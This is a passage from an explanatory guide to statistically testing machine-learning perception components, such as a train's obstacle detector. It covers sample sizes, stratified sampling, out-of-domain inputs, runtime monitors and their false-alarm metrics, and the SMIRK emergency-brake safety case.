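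For the two models from the Qwen family, Wan and Wang looked at the questions that the models answered correctly both in their original form and after each change was applied alone. The models failed between 26% and 29% of those questions under at least one combination of changes, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests. The lower figure is how often a combined test fails if all combinations are equally common, and the higher figure is the share of questions with at least one weakness.

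Wan and Wang then asked how many of the vulnerable questions a tester could find with only 25 combined tests per question. For the Qwen models, random selection found 43% to 44% and pairwise covering arrays found 53% to 57%. Methods that used knowledge of likely weaknesses found more. Testing the strongest changes first found 65% to 68%, and using an order learned from the failures of other models found about 80%.

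An auditor can use both kinds of test set. A pairwise set could first reveal that the detector fails in snow at night. A random sample of people on snowy nights would then show how often it fails in those conditions, and the share of snowy nights in the domain would show how much these failures add to the overall failure rate.

### How many cases must a component pass?

The simplest rule applies when the auditor accepts no failures at all. If a component fails with probability *p*, it passes one random case with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent cases with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants this probability to be no larger than a small number *α* if *p* is at the permitted limit:

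(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *α*.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(*α*) / ln(1 − *p*).

For a limit of one failure in 1,000 and *α* = 5%, the result is 2,994.2, so the auditor needs 2,995 cases without a failure. Testers then say they have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. This means that a component with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that there is a 95% probability that this particular component meets the limit.

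To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below a small value *p*, an auditor needs roughly *n* = 3/*p* tests, all of them passed. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*, a column for quality engineers, gives the example of 300 passed tests for a failure rate below 1%. For a rate below one in a million, the auditor needs about 3 million passed tests.

The test cases must be independent and relevant to the requirement. If the requirement concerns people on the track, pictures of an empty track don't count. Consecutive video frames of the same person provide little more evidence than a single encounter.

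The rule can also reject components that meet the requirement. A detector that misses one person in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 cases without a miss. To have a 95% chance, its miss rate would have to be about 58 times lower than the permitted rate.

### Which of the two errors is dangerous?

An auditor who allows some failures needs more cases but treats good components more fairly. Wiesbrock gives a formula for this situation. The limit is again *p*₀, and the true failure rate *p* is probably about half of it. The auditor can make two errors, rejecting a component that is as good as expected or accepting one that only just reaches the limit. In Wiesbrock's formula, *α* is the permitted probability of the first error and *β* that of the second:

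*n* ≥ (*z*₁₋α √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₁₋β √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p* − *p*₀)².

The *z* values come from the normal distribution and are 1.645 for an error probability of 5% and 0.842 for 20%. The square roots describe how much the results of individual cases vary. If the expected rate is close to the limit, the denominator is small and the test needs many cases, because the auditor has to distinguish between two similar rates.

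Accepting a bad detector is the dangerous error. In quality control, *α* is called the producer's risk and *β* the consumer's risk, the names that Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Attributes Acceptance Sampling* uses. For a limit of 0.1% and an expected rate of 0.05%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Risk of rejecting the good detector (*α*) | Risk of accepting the bad detector (*β*) | Cases needed |
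|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 31,500 |
| 20% | 5% | 20,100 |
| 5% | 20% | 16,100 |

In the first row, the auditor would accept the detector with up to 22 misses. The last row needs the fewest pictures, but one in five detectors at the limit would pass. If pictures are scarce, the auditor should therefore accept a larger *α* and keep *β* small, although this would send more good detectors back to their developers.

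The formula uses a normal distribution to approximate the binomial distribution of the number of failures, as does NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the American standards institute's statistics handbook. The approximation works well with 20 or more expected failures and badly with only one or two. Wiesbrock's other formula is *n* ≥ (*z*/*d*)² *p̂*, where *p̂* is the measured failure rate and *d* the permitted margin of error. It is unusable if there are no failures, because it then gives *n* ≥ 0, which would mean that no test was necessary. The zero-failure rule is the right one to use in that case.

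### Recalculating a published example

In a less demanding example from Wiesbrock and Großmann, a developer claims a failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point. With *α* = 20% and a power (the probability of confirming a true claim) of 80%, they calculate that the developer needs at least 9,326 tests with at most 513 failures.

In their explanation, *α* limits the probability of accepting a false claim, the dangerous error, whereas in Wiesbrock's 2026 formula it limits the probability of the harmless error. Both limits are 20% in this example, so the swap doesn't affect the calculation, but it could in other cases. An auditor should therefore state in words which error each number limits.

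The limit of 513 failures is too high. It is 5.5% of 9,326, the upper end of the claimed range. A component with a true failure rate of 5.5% would produce 513 failures on average, so it would pass about half the time, well above the intended 20%. A component with the claimed rate of 5% would fail the test about 1% of the time.

If a 5% failure rate is acceptable and 5.5% is not, the formula above gives about 5,630 tests, with at most 295 failures. A two-sided test, which can also detect components that are better than claimed, would need about 8,900, which is closer to the published number. With 9,326 tests, the auditor could set the limit at 489 failures and reduce both error rates to about 14%.

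The example covers only one of the 18 cells in our small ontology. Repeating it for every cell would take almost 168,000 tests. Wiesbrock and Großmann consider so many tests excessive for a whole domain and suggest generating test data and distributing the cases more cleverly.

### Spreading the cases over the cells

In *stratified sampling*, the auditor decides in advance how many cases to take from each cell, draws them at random within the cell and weights the results. Let *w*ᵢ be the share of cell *i* in the domain, *p*ᵢ its failure rate and *n*ᵢ its number of cases. The variance of the overall estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

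∑ *w*ᵢ² *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *n*ᵢ.

The simplest choice is to give each cell its natural share of the cases. *Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, makes the variance as small as possible for a fixed total *n*:

*n*ᵢ = *n* · *w*ᵢ √(*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)) / ∑ *w*ⱼ √(*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)).

A cell receives more cases if it is common or if its results vary a lot. When failure rates are well below 50%, results vary more as the rate rises. Wiesbrock and Großmann also name Neyman allocation, but their printed formula lacks the square root and makes *n*ᵢ proportional to *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). The next table shows how each method distributes 10,000 pictures of people, using the miss rates from the earlier table.

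| Weather and light | Natural shares | Neyman allocation | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, day | 4,300 | 2,176 | 773 |
| Clear, night | 2,700 | 3,050 | 2,418 |
| Rain, day | 1,300 | 1,139 | 700 |
| Rain, night | 700 | 1,115 | 1,248 |
| Snow, day | 400 | 637 | 713 |
| Snow, night | 600 | 1,883 | 4,148 |
| Standard error, in percentage points | 0.075 | 0.062 | 0.075 |

With Neyman allocation, 10,000 pictures are as informative as a simple random sample of about 14,500. The printed formula omits the square root, presumably by mistake. It takes so many pictures from snowy nights that too few remain for clear weather, and the advantage disappears. This would happen with any numbers, because inserting the printed formula into the variance gives ∑ *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *n*, which is exactly the variance with natural shares. An auditor who followed it would estimate every failure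 rate and gain no precision.

The combinatorial choice, an equal number of test cases for each row, would give a standard error of 0.069 points after reweighting. In this example, that is slightly more precise than a random sample of the same size, but without reweighting, the average would be wrong by a factor of two.

Neyman allocation requires the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure. Wiesbrock and Großmann suggest first running a small random test to estimate them roughly. If a cell has no failures in this first test, its estimated rate would be zero and the formula would assign it no further cases. To avoid this, they replace the zero with 1/(*m* + 1), where *m* is the number of cases tested in the cell. After 99 passed cases, for example, the auditor would assume a failure rate of 1%.

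The standard formula also assumes that every picture costs the same, but staging a person on a snowy night costs far more than photographing one on a sunny day. When costs differ, statisticians divide each cell's share by the square root of its cost per case, so a cell whose pictures cost four times as much gets half the weight it otherwise would.

### When an average hides a failing group

The detector in the example misses 0.57% of people overall, so it would pass a requirement to miss at most 1%. But it misses 4% of people on snowy nights, and measuring the overall average more precisely would not reveal this.

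Even a test without a single miss may not rule out poor performance in one condition. If an auditor tests 2,995 randomly chosen encounters with people, about 180 of them will take place on snowy nights. If the detector finds everyone, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 0.1% of people overall, but only that it misses fewer than 1.7% on snowy nights. To support the 0.1% claim for snowy nights as well, the auditor needs 2,995 encounters on snowy nights, and to support it for each of the six conditions, 17,970 in total.

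If a detector must pass in every group, the auditor need not make the individual tests stricter to limit the risk of approving a detector that exceeds the limit in some group. Such a detector has at most a 5% chance of passing in that group, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing overall. However, requiring a pass in every group makes a good detector more likely to fail. If each of ten groups has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good detector, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. The auditor can reduce this chance by testing more cases per group.

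The same reasoning applies to fairness. In 2024, Wiesbrock and Großmann proposed that testers who want skin colour to play no role should include all skin colours equally often. This gives each group the same weight in the average, but the average can still hide differences between groups, so Wiesbrock later demanded a separate limit on the miss rate for each group. But at his limit of one miss in 100 million, the zero-failure rule requires about 300 million encounters per group.

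### When the required rate is too low to test

Staging 300 million encounters between trains and people is impractical. Sahu and Carlan (2024) argue in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* that it is infeasible to measure rates such as the share of missed objects on data for all potential real situations. They recommend limiting the test data while still covering critical inputs, an approach inspired by software tests that target likely defects.

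Random tests are impractical for verifying extremely low failure rates, but they are quite feasible for rates of one in 100 or one in 1,000. A detector that passes 500 difficult cases may still fail at an unknown rate in the domain.

Using several detectors is one way to meet a strict safety target when testing can only establish a higher error rate for each detector. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculate the risk for slow, unstaffed freight trains. They statistically estimate the misclassification risk of a single channel, then work up to a system of three independent two-channel modules and a voter that combines their outputs. They conclude that such a system can deserve high confidence even though its neural networks make mistakes.

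If two independent detectors each miss one person in 1,000, and the train brakes when either reports a person, the combined system misses only one in a million. An auditor could support the one-in-1,000 claim for each detector with 2,995 test cases.

But detectors may fail in the same conditions. If two detectors both have the miss rates in the table, and their errors are independent within each row, multiplying their overall rates implies that both miss the same person about once in 31,000 encounters. The correct figure, found by squaring the miss rate in each row and then averaging, is about once in 8,700, because both detectors are weak on snowy nights. The rate is higher still if they also tend to miss the same people within a row. The auditor therefore has to test how often the detectors fail together, and a second camera of the same kind helps less than a sensor that works differently,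 such as radar.

### A statistical certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), Levy and Perl propose a two-stage method for turning such calculations into a certificate for regulators. They object that the AI Act and similar frameworks neither define an acceptable failure rate nor provide a way to check it.

In the first stage of certification, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability *δ* and a range *ε* of changes that the component must withstand, such as a certain amount of glare or image noise. Under this scheme, the choice of *δ* counts as a value judgment, comparable to setting a speed limit, and is therefore not left to engineers. In the second stage, the developer estimates an upper bound on the failure probability. The component receives the certificate if this bound does not exceed *δ*.

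For the second stage, Levy and Perl use two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA, which need only the component's inputs and outputs, including its confidence scores. RoMA starts with one picture that the component classifies correctly and works as follows:

1. The program creates many random variations of the picture within the range *ε*.
2. For each variation, it records the highest confidence that the component assigns to any wrong answer.
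3. It checks with a statistical test whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, it applies a mathematical transformation and checks again.
4. From the fitted normal curve, it calculates how likely a random variation is to push a wrong answer above a set confidence threshold.

gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of pictures from one category, such as pictures of pedestrians, and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the difference between a sample average and the true average, to add a safety margin.

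The method's most important assumption is that scores are normally distributed, which lets it estimate the probability of failures that never appeared in the sample. To estimate a probability of one in a billion, it relies on the curve six standard deviations above the mean, but the highest of 1,000 random scores will usually be only a little more than three above it. Scores can therefore look normal in the sample but follow a different distribution further out.

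Levy and Perl report that RoMA deviated by less than 1% from exact calculations on small collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, with 300 neurons. For typing errors in text, it came within 0.17% of the exact values, with robustness scores of about 94%, even though the scores often failed the normality test. These results are encouraging for moderate failure rates but are hardly evidence about one failure in a billion. Levy and Perl accept that the method offers no formal guarantee if the scores fail the normality test. In that case, they suggest narrowing the range of changes until the scores look normal, or checking every possible variation, which is practical only for small problems.

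Hoeffding's inequality creates a second difficulty. For the upper bound to stay below *δ*, the safety margin alone must be no larger than *δ*, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. With *α* as the permitted probability of error, the one-sided version of the inequality then requires

*n* ≥ ln(1/*α*) / (2*δ*²).

For *δ* = 0.1% and 95% confidence, this formula gives about 1.5 million pictures, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure rule. Levy and Perl's example uses a *δ* of one in a billion and 99% confidence, which requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures. They acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are very conservative and could prevent safe models from obtaining a certificate. Certifying any model at this target would require a different inequality.

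The certificate is also limited because gRoMA examines only pictures that the detector already classifies correctly. It therefore measures how often a change spoils a correct answer and leaves out people the detector misses in unchanged pictures. A detector that misses 4% of people on snowy nights could still receive an excellent score from the other 96%. An auditor would also need the ordinary miss rate from a representative test.

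Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with a car's emergency braking camera, but report no measurements from a real system. They divide the permitted risk among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, and weight each by how often it occurs. Their target is one failure per billion hours of operation, whereas RoMA calculates a probability per changed picture. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, and not every misclassified picture leads to an accident. To connect the two figures, an engineer must know how often the car meets a pedestrian and how many misclassified pictures in a row would prevent it from braking in time.

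The first stage is useful even without RoMA. If an authority publishes the permitted failure rate and the conditions before the test, the developer can't adjust the limit to suit the result, and another tester can repeat the test against the same limit. An auditor could then check the limit with a representative sample and the zero-failure rule, which needs no assumption about how the confidence scores are distributed.

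## How is a component tested with inputs it was not built for?

In out-of-domain tests, the auditor gives the obstacle detector inputs such as a picture taken through a muddy lens and observes what the train does next. These tests are necessary because most learned components produce an ordinary-looking output for any input.

### Why a classifier answers when no answer applies

Suppose a classifier assigns every picture one of three labels: "clear track", "person" or "vehicle". It first calculates a raw score *z* for each label and then converts the scores into confidences with a function called softmax:

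confidence in label *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / ∑ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The confidences for the three labels always add up to 100%, even if none of the labels fits. If a sofa is lying on the rails, the scores might be 0 for "clear track", 1 for "person" and 4 for "vehicle". The classifier then reports a vehicle with 94% confidence.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise into a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. They attribute this to the exponential function, which turns small differences between scores into large differences between confidences. *GIM* (2020), which proposes a remedy, describes a network trained to tell three groups of points apart. The network assigned points from a fourth group to the third, also with high confidence.

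Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, are common, and they can become more confident in their predictions as inputs get further from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, in almost every direction, confidence in one label approaches 100% as an input is multiplied by ever larger factors. Such a network applies a linear formula within each region of the input space. The scaled input eventually stays within one region, where the gaps between the raw scores grow in proportion to the factor, and softmax converts these growing gaps into higher confidence. The theorem doesn't apply directly to pictures, because pixel brightness has an upper limit.

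Developers can reduce the effect by also training the network to give all labels equal confidence on noise images. They can also add a label for everything else. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that this label prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. However, a picture of a sofa on an otherwise normal track may not be far from the training data.

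A detector that draws boxes around objects can also fail by not drawing one. If a sofa on the track resembles nothing in the training data, the detector may treat it as background, and the braking software then receives the same output as for a clear track. The auditor must therefore also evaluate cases where the detector draws no box.

### Outside the domain, or never learned?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides everything a system could encounter into regions. The domain is one part of the world, and the trained component covers only part of the domain, with gaps even there. The paper illustrates these regions with a traffic sign detector for cars sold in Europe.

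| Where the input lies | Traffic sign detector | Obstacle detector | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | a Chinese sign | dense fog | a safe reaction |
| Inside the domain, but the training data barely cover it | a rare sign that appears in only a few training pictures | a person lying in the snow at night | the correct answer |
| Inside the domain and the data, but the component did not learn it | a sign that the network failed to learn because the developer chose the settings with the best overall score | people in yellow vests, whom the detector misses despite many examples | the correct answer |

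Researchers often call all these inputs *out-of-distribution*, meaning that they differ from what the component learned. The auditor has to separate them because, under the domain statement, the component must give an answer for inputs in the last two rows. If the detector gives no answer for a picture of a person in the snow, that is better than reporting a clear track, but it still counts as a failure. Otherwise, a developer could excuse every miss by calling the picture unusual. The last two rows need different remedies, more data in one case and different training in the other, and telling them apart usually requires access to the training data.

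The domain statement can also be wrong. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes a take-off component whose domain ends at Mach 0.4, or 40% of the speed of sound. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed this speed during take-off. If the component is meant for them too, the domain should include these higher speeds, and someone has to correct the requirement.

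The opposite mistake, treating unfamiliar input as normal, is harder to notice. If the take-off domain lists only altitude and airspeed, data from a flight in unusually warm air can pass as normal input even though the component responds wrongly at that temperature. Kaakai and colleagues call such data *novelty*. A monitor may be unable to detect it because the developer did not know which feature to watch and so left it out of the domain description. Low sun causes the same problem for a detector whose domain description omits it.

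*Adversarial inputs*, which an attacker deliberately alters to deceive the component, need a separate test. For example, an attacker might paint black lines on a road so that a car mistakes them for lane markings. The original input usually lies inside the domain, and a correct answer still exists. Unlike fog, which arises by chance, an attacker searches for the most damaging change and may pick one that the monitor fails to detect. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024), a survey of runtime monitors, therefore recommends dedicated monitors against such attacks.

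### From the domain statement to a list of test inputs

The auditor can start by negating each limit in the domain statement. Nessler and colleagues want this statement to include every relevant restriction or condition, and each one leads to at least one test. For our detector, the tests would cover a high-speed line instead of a regional one, hail or smoke instead of rain and snow, and fog with visibility of 200 metres instead of at least 300. The domain's "day and night" excludes nothing, so the auditor can't negate it.

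This method misses anything the statement doesn't mention, so the auditor adds foreign objects. The survey by Ferreira et al. gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a system whose labels don't include dogs.

 

On a railway, the object could be a sofa or a cow. The auditor must read the requirement closely. If the detector has to report any object near the rails, a cow belongs to the domain even if the detector has no label for cows.

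Ferreira and colleagues divide changed conditions into changes in image quality, such as fog, and changes in content, such as an overturned truck or pedestrians in winter clothes when the training pictures showed summer. Image-cleaning software or a backup sensor can help with changes in image quality but not with changes in content. Owners also move systems to places their developers did not plan for. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads that ends up in Britain.

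The auditor then simulates sensor faults, such as noise, shifted pixels, or vibration from a worn camera mounting. Some faults produce inputs that look valid. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000, which lies inside the take-off domain. Only a comparison with an independent source could reveal the error. Each picture from a frozen camera also looks normal, so a monitor has to compare consecutive pictures.

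Researchers often save effort by taking out-of-domain objects from a second dataset with different labels, or by adding artificial fog and noise to existing pictures. An auditor can do the same, but must check that the second dataset contains nothing from the component's domain.

The test inputs should range from close to the component's intended domain to far outside it. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) recommends compiling scenarios inside the domain, outside it and on the borderline. For fog, the auditor could choose visibilities of 310, 290, 200, 100 and 20 metres. A completely black picture is easy to recognise as foreign, while fog with a visibility of 290 metres looks almost the same as fog with 310. Testing a monitor only on black pictures and random noise will therefore overstate how well it recognises foreign inputs.

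At 310 metres, the detector must still work normally. Kaakai and co-authors call an input with one property at its permitted limit an *edge case*, and an input at a corner of the domain a *corner case*. Some corner cases are impossible, such as an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways. The auditor can leave these out, except when simulating a faulty sensor that reports them.

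### Writing down the expected response

The auditor states the expected response before the test, because almost any behaviour can seem reasonable afterwards. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), the safety case for an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians, contains two requirements of this kind. The component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds. It must also reject false detections that don't resemble the training data, so that the car doesn't brake unnecessarily.

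The word "resemble" is still vague. Hodge and colleagues ask for measurable requirements, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a stated detection rate. For individual inputs, the auditor can use a table like this one.

| Test input | Acceptable response | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Person on the track, visibility 310 metres | the detector reports the person | a miss or a refusal |
| Person on the track, visibility 290 metres | the detector reports the person, or an alarm makes the train slow down or stop | the train continues as if the track were clear |
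| Visibility 20 metres | an alarm, after which the train slows down or stops | the train continues at full speed |
| Sofa on the track | the detector reports an obstacle under any label, or raises an alarm | "clear track" |
| Mud on the lens | an alarm and a switch to another sensor, or a stop | "clear track" |
| Frozen camera picture | an alarm within a stated time | the train relies on the old picture |

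### What counts as failing safely?

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) gives two examples of safe failure: electrical fuses and the dead man's switch on trains, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go. The equivalent for a learned component is the *reject option*, where the component reports that it can't give a reliable answer and a person typically examines the input instead. A driverless train has nobody on board to do this, so it needs a remote operator or an automatic reaction.

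The learned component doesn't have to produce this reaction itself. In the scheme of Kaakai and colleagues, the surrounding software filters out inputs from outside the trained model's domain or switches to another function, so that the model never receives them. An auditor can therefore accept a network that classifies an image from a muddy lens as "clear track", provided that other software reliably discards this output before it reaches the braking logic.

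A correct label outside the domain is welcome but not required. If the detector finds a person in dense fog, the auditor can't conclude that it will find the next one. A safe outcome can also hide a weakness. If the detector mistakes the sofa for a vehicle, the train will stop safely, but the detector might classify a sofa of another colour as background. The auditor should therefore record the component's output and the train's reaction separately.

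### How a runtime monitor decides

Most monitors calculate a score for each input and raise an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. They differ in what they measure.

The simplest monitors use the component's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence tends to be lower for foreign inputs than for correctly classified ones, even though the digit reader was 91% confident about noise. The developer can set a high threshold and reject every input that scores below it, with hardly any extra computing. But Varshney points out that a classifier's confidence usually depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between two labels. The position of that boundary is largely arbitrary where there are no training data, so the distance means little there.

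Other monitors measure how far an input is from the training data. The developer runs the training pictures through the network and records the activity of an inner layer as a list of numbers. Pictures with the same label form a cluster. In use, the monitor calculates how far a new picture is from the nearest cluster, often relative to the cluster's spread. For example, if a value averages 10 for pictures of people, a new picture with a value of 14 is suspicious if the value typically varies by 1, but not if it typically varies by 4. According to Ferreira and colleagues, different layers work best for different datasets, and there are no firm rules for choosing a layer.

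A monitor can also use *reconstruction error*. A second network, called an autoencoder, learns to compress ordinary railway pictures into a few numbers and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy triggers the alarm. This method can miss some failures because the autoencoder learns different features from the detector, and may accurately rebuild a picture on which the detector fails.

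The fourth approach compares several answers for the same picture. The answers come from different networks, or from one network run repeatedly while the monitor randomly switches off some of the network's units. Widely different answers suggest that the input is unfamiliar. This takes more computing time, and networks that share training data may give the same wrong answer, so a different type of sensor, such as a laser scanner, is again the better check.

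A developer can build the monitor into the component or wrap it around the component as a separate program. A built-in monitor saves computing time, but changing it can mean retraining the whole network and repeating the tests. A different team can develop and test a separate monitor.

The auditor must also decide which inputs should trigger an alarm. Under the usual definition, described in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), a perfect monitor flags every input from outside the training distribution and no others. It would therefore have to raise the same alarms for two components trained on the same pictures, even if only one of them could cope with light fog. The paper favours judging a monitor by how many of the component's errors it catches.

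### Missed alarms and false alarms

The *miss rate* is the share of out-of-domain inputs that trigger no alarm, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of valid inputs that trigger one. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate, so a single figure for either rate is not very informative.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-domain input gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen valid one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect monitor reaches 100%. Suppose three valid pictures score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two out-of-domain pictures score 0.4 and 0.9. The out-of-domain picture has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

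Another common measure is the rate of *false positives at 95% detection*. The tester sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 95% of the out-of-domain inputs, then counts how many valid inputs it also flags. Ferreira and colleagues list the reverse measure, in which the tester sets the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of the valid inputs, then counts how many out-of-domain inputs it flags. The two figures can differ considerably, so an auditor who reads "at 95%" in a report must check which measure was used.

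None of these measures takes into account how rare out-of-domain inputs are. Suppose one input in 1,000 is out of domain, and a monitor detects 95% of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are out of domain and 99,900 are valid. The monitor raises 95 true alarms and

99,900 × 5% = 4,995 false alarms.

Fewer than 2% of the monitor's alarms are genuine. A camera that takes ten pictures a second records 100,000 in less than three hours, and the monitor raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. On a test set with equal numbers of valid and foreign inputs, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be genuine. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much more common than the other, and also report a measure based on the share of genuine alarms.

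For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Raising an alarm only after three suspicious pictures in a row could reduce it. If the errors were independent, the false alarm rate would drop from 5% to 0.0125%, while detection would fall from 95% to 86%. But errors on consecutive pictures are not independent, so the real improvement will be smaller.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Among the 100,000 inputs, the monitor misses 5 foreign inputs and raises 4,995 false alarms. A stricter setting that detects only 80% of foreign inputs but has a false alarm rate of 1% would miss 20 and raise 999 false alarms. The first setting is better if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, but the second is better if a miss is only 100 times as bad.

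If the auditor measures the false alarm rate on a representative verification dataset, the result applies to normal operation, but the detection rate applies only to the foreign inputs the auditor collected. A detection rate of 95% could mean that the monitor catches every black picture but only 90% of the foggy ones, so the auditor should report the rate separately for each kind of input and each distance. To claim with 95% confidence that the monitor detects at least 95% of muddy lenses, the auditor needs 59 independent examples without a miss.

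### Following the alarm to the brakes

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) points out that detecting that an input differs from the training data gives little information about how the system will then perform. The auditor must therefore test the whole chain, from the camera to the train slowing down or stopping.

Time is often the deciding factor. Suppose a train travelling at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared. It needs about 198 metres to stop. If someone is standing 300 metres ahead, the camera, the monitor and the braking software have about six seconds before the brakes must take effect. Waiting for three suspicious pictures takes only a fraction of a second. But if the system hands the decision to a remote operator who needs ten seconds to understand the picture, the train travels 167 metres before it starts to brake and stops 65 metres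 past the person, so the system fails even though the monitor worked correctly. SMIRK's developers made a similar check when they compared their four-second limit with the braking distances of a car at different speeds.

Sudden reactions can be dangerous too. Ferreira and colleagues note that handing control to a human driver is hazardous when there is little time to react, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) adds that a self-driving car can't pause its perception until the images look familiar again. A train can usually stop safely, but it should not stop in a tunnel full of smoke. Smoke is outside the detector's domain, so a monitor that always brakes on out-of-domain inputs would stop the train there.

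Such systems need a way to keep moving. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) suggests either a redundant branch, with different training data or sensors, or an emergency mode that ends the journey as soon as possible. The train could switch to radar and slow down. At 35 km/h, with two seconds to react, it would stop within about 87 metres, which is enough if the radar reliably detects people at 100 metres. The auditor then has to test the radar in fog and smoke as thoroughly as the camera in clear weather. Ferreira and co-authors regard safe fallbacks as a neglected problem, because it is hard to design a simple controller that can run a complex system without relying on learned perception itself.

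If each false alarm triggers the emergency brake, passengers may fall and the line may be blocked for hours. If false alarms go to an operator instead, the operator will soon stop taking alarms seriously. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) warns that a monitor that rejects too many valid inputs makes the whole system too passive.

The auditor can run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, as some researchers have done in driving simulators, to measure how many dangerous situations the monitor prevents and how much it reduces service. The auditor should also record when the alarm starts, when the train reacts and whether it returns to normal operation after the fog lifts.

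Published work offers few examples of how to test a component with unfamiliar inputs. *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021) examined 90 papers on practical systems and found only a few that reported checks during operation, such as failure monitors or voting between redundant parts. Hodge and colleagues also found that most research on unfamiliar inputs looks at their effect on the component and neglects how that effect spreads through the system.

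## What have out-of-domain tests found, and how far can the results be trusted?

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* gives the full requirements, data and results for one out-of-domain test, so anyone can recalculate it. The test is part of the safety case for SMIRK, the pedestrian emergency braking system. Most other evidence comes from studies that compare many monitors on standard image datasets.

### An emergency brake that must ignore cones

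SMIRK, a demonstrator from a Swedish research project, runs only in a simulator. Its developers kept the domain very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a constant direction at less than 15 km/h.

When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera picture. If the network draws a box around one, the monitor, an autoencoder, checks the contents of the box. If the reconstruction error is large, the monitor treats the object as foreign and the car doesn't brake.

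An alarm from the monitor makes our driverless train slow down or stop, but in SMIRK it cancels the braking, because a driver is still in control and needless emergency braking can kill. A false alarm in SMIRK therefore means that the system fails to brake for a real pedestrian.

The developers used five simple shapes as foreign objects and gave each dataset its own shapes and its own people.

| Dataset | Pedestrians | Foreign shapes |
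|---|---|---|
| Development data | man in casual clothes, woman in business casual clothes, man in business clothes | cylinder |
| Internal test data | woman in casual clothes, man in business casual clothes | sphere, cone |
| Verification data | woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | cube, pyramid |

Each pedestrian appeared in 616 scenarios that varied in speed, direction and distance. Each shape crossed the road in 20 scenarios, from the left or the right at ten distances. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network led the verification, which used 208,884 pictures.

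| Result on the verification data | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per picture, within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Sequences of five pictures with at least two misses, within 80 metres | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the monitor, the network would have failed the first requirement. It made 330 false detections, about half of them pyramids and half children. The monitor rejected every cube and pyramid and reduced the number of false detections to 23. Most of these were distant children for whom the network had drawn a badly fitting bounding box, and braking for them would have been right anyway.

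The developers conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but whether it meets the third is doubtful. As worded, that requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, whereas the developers use a limit of 3% in the results. With the monitor, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

### Whom did the monitor reject?

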